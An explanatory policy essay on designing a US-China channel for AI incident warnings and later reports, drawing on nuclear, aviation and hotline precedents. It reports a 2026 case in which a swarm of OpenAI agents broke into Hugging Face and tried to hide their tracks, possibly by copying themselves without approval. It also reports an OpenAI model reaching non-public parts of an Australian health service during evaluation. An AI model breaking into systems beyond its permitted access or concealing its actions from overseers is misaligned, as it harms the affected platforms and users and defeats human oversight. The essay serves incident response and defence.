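A warning and a technical report have different purposes, so a channel designed for one may handle the other badly. NIST's *Information sharing incident reporting and incident response frontier AI risks*, a set of slides from the Frontier Model Forum, separates incident response, which happens in real time among the people affected, from sharing knowledge about weaknesses and threats. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* likewise lists notification and later review as separate functions of a standing dialogue.

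The incident channel did not yet exist in July 2026, when an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, according to Lim and Kok. Developers from many countries, including China, post model weights and datasets on the platform. According to the headline of an article Lim and Kok link to, the agents tried to cover their tracks.

Beijing might have read this event very badly. Hundreds of American agents had broken into a site that holds the work of Chinese companies, and from outside this could look like espionage or an attempt to tamper with Chinese models. Suppose the channel had been running. A useful first notice could have fitted on one page:

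1. Autonomous agents built by OpenAI have entered systems at Hugging Face.
2. The US government did not order this and, so far as it knows, nobody else did.
3. The agents are still active, or have stopped, or nobody is sure yet.
4. Chinese developers with accounts there should replace their access keys and check the files they have recently downloaded.
5. A named officer will send the next update at a stated time.

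The second point is the most valuable and the hardest to prove. The notice should go out even if half of it is marked "unknown", because agents that conceal their actions can leave investigators uncertain for days.

A later report would explain how the agents came to do this, so that other laboratories could prevent it from happening again. It might resemble reports under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which cover the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role in them, the root cause and the corrective steps, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The code requires companies to file a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident, which suits an investigation but is too slow for an emergency.

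For a case like Hugging Face, the two documents might divide the details as follows:

| Detail | First notice | Later report | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and systems affected | What is known so far | Full timeline | Low |
| Who or what started it | Best current judgement | Judgement with evidence | Low |
| Signs of intrusion to look for | The few that help at once | A longer list | Some, since it shows what defenders watch |
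| Any unpatched software flaw | Only that one exists; details go to the software's maker | Details once a fix is out | High until users install the fix |
| Prompts and tools that organised the swarm | Nothing | A general description | High |
| How the agents hid their tracks | That records may be unreliable | Which records to protect, without the commands | High if exact |

The last two rows are the difficult ones. Exactly how 700 agents came to work together on a break-in is what would teach the most to a Chinese laboratory that runs its own agents, and also to a criminal. The report could leave out the code and describe the failure in general terms, for example that the agents could start copies of themselves without approval, if that turned out to be the cause.

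This incident may not have triggered the channel, since under the one-hour test that depends on whether Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure. Another case would almost certainly fall below the threshold. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during internal training and evaluation, and that the company found no evidence that it had accessed individual patients' records. Chinese developers who run similar exercises would still benefit from knowing how the model got out, so reports should also cover incidents that didn't warrant a warning.

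### Nuclear accidents, aircraft and unanswered calls

Governments have previously agreed to warn each other about accidents. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Within five months, countries had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which China and the United States have both joined.

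The convention specifies much of what the AI channel leaves undefined. It applies to accidents whose radioactive release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The country where the accident happens must "forthwith" tell the states that may be affected what happened, when and where, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must then supply further details, such as the likely cause and the weather, as they become available. Each member names a contact point that must be reachable at all times.

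Negotiators of an AI agreement could copy the provisions on contact points and two-stage information almost word for word. The trigger is harder to copy. Instruments in other countries detect fallout, so a government that hides a reactor accident will probably get caught. But an AI system that escapes its developer's control inside a data centre may leave no trace abroad until it does damage.

Aviation is a better model for the later report. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the FAA, the American aviation regulator. Pilots and controllers describe their mistakes, and NASA removes their names. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. NASA's promise of confidentiality is credible because NASA does not license pilots. China runs its own confidential system. For accidents, international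 rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. The stated purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

*Incident reporting* borrows this approach, proposing a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive scheme. But a laboratory's report of an error, unlike a pilot's, could help its competitors, and it could also embarrass the laboratory's government. American and Chinese companies would also need a body that both trusted to remove their names from reports. Neither government could easily fill NASA's role for the other country's companies, so an institute in a third country, such as Singapore, might have to.

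The most discouraging precedents are the hotlines between Washington and Beijing. The leaders' line dates from 1998 and the defence line from 2008, according to Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. Karson and Koh list what happened when the Americans needed them:

| Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1999, US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Calls on the leaders' line went unanswered |
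| 2001, collision of military aircraft near Hainan | Calls on the leaders' line went unanswered |
| 2022, Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | China left the defence line dormant and cancelled other military talks |
| 2023, Chinese balloon over the United States | China left the defence line dormant |

The equipment worked in these cases. China seems to have stayed silent to show anger or to gain time while its leaders decided what to say. A new AI hotline would not change that by itself. The defence hotline also needs 48 hours' notice for a call, so it is useless for an incident that unfolds in minutes.

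In the one reported success, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff used the defence line in 2020 to reassure his Chinese counterpart, after American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. Ruhl points out that most crisis calls are secret, so the public record may make hotlines look less effective than they are.

Washington and Moscow did better with a channel for routine messages. Their leaders had set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when the Soviet ambassador had to send his telegrams by Western Union messenger. In 1987 the two countries agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed around the clock and mostly pass on notifications that treaties require. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that people often cite the centers as a model for AI, but warns of their limitations.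 When Russia suspended its part in the New START treaty in 2023, it stopped sending that treaty's notifications but said it would continue to announce missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

Routine use probably explains some of that resilience. An officer who sends a message every week notices when the line fails, and an ordinary message doesn't commit anyone politically. Karson and Koh therefore want regular exchanges between emergencies. They want civilian agencies to run them because China often cuts military contacts first. The two sides could begin with a monthly test message and a short list of incidents that are already public.

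### False reports, silence and software flaws

A government could misuse the channel by reporting its own cyberattack as an AI accident, or by inventing a flaw in a rival's model so that the rival withdraws it. Karson and Koh try to limit this by excluding hostile acts attributed to a state, but in the first hours after an incident it may be unclear whether the exclusion applies.

The recipient should therefore treat a notice as an unverified claim. It can keep its defences up, look for the signs that the notice describes and ask for logs later. A false notice can also damage the sender's credibility. If the American notice about Hugging Face had said that the agents had stopped, and Chinese users had then seen them still running, Beijing would have had good reason to doubt the next notice. This makes false reports risky for a government that expects to need the channel again, though perhaps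 not for one planning a single large attack.

Governments are more likely to stay silent, because the channel is voluntary, officials dislike admitting failure, and companies may not tell them about incidents in the first place. Karson and Koh concede that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries. They would start on the channel anyway, because setting it up will take time and waiting for mature reporting systems may take too long. They are probably right, as long as neither government treats a month without reports as proof that nothing has gone wrong. Public reports by companies, victims and independent researchers can partly make up for what governments don't share; the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, became known without any such channel.

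China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities ban people from telling most foreigners about undisclosed flaws. They also require a company that learns of a flaw in its own product to tell the industry ministry within two days. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry shares this information with bodies tied to China's main intelligence service. An American laboratory that warns a Chinese company about a flaw therefore has to assume that Chinese intelligence may learn of it before customers have a fix.

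This is a good reason to leave unpatched flaws out of first notices, but not to give up on warnings. American agencies also keep some software flaws secret for their own use, so neither side can expect the other to ignore a detailed description of a flaw. The product's maker should get the details directly and prepare a fix as fast as it can. The Chinese government could presumably let its officials tell Washington about flaws that the ban keeps Chinese laboratories from reporting to CAISI, but it has not said that it will. Many AI incidents involve no software flaw, and the rule does not cover reports about those.

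### The channel under the four questions

Export law is hardly an obstacle to sharing incident reports. A first notice consists of times, places and advice, none of which is controlled technology. If the incident is an intrusion, the exceptions for responding to cyber incidents cover some of the additional information. A later report is not subject to the American regulations if it is published. China's broad rules on important data and state secrets could delay a report more than they delay a notice that a minister has personally approved.

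A first notice goes to the other government, and the sender can't control who reads it after that. Washington should write each one as if the Chinese military will see it, and Beijing will surely write its own with the American military in mind. This is another reason to keep notices short.

A notice about the Hugging Face incident would have revealed to Beijing that OpenAI's agents could break into a major platform, but newspapers soon reported that anyway. A notice about an incident that has not become public would reveal more, since it could show that a secret model exists or that a particular network is weak. The sender can describe the effects and the danger without naming the model, though the recipient may guess which one it is. A later report could expose more engineering detail, but its writers have time to remove that detail and to wait for fixes.

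Both presidents have endorsed the channel, so officials have permission to use it for now. China's record with the hotlines suggests that they may lose that permission in the kind of crisis the channel is meant for. Reports published after an incident depend less on political relations. If a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou publishes a careful account of what went wrong, engineers in the other country can read it even when the two governments aren't talking.
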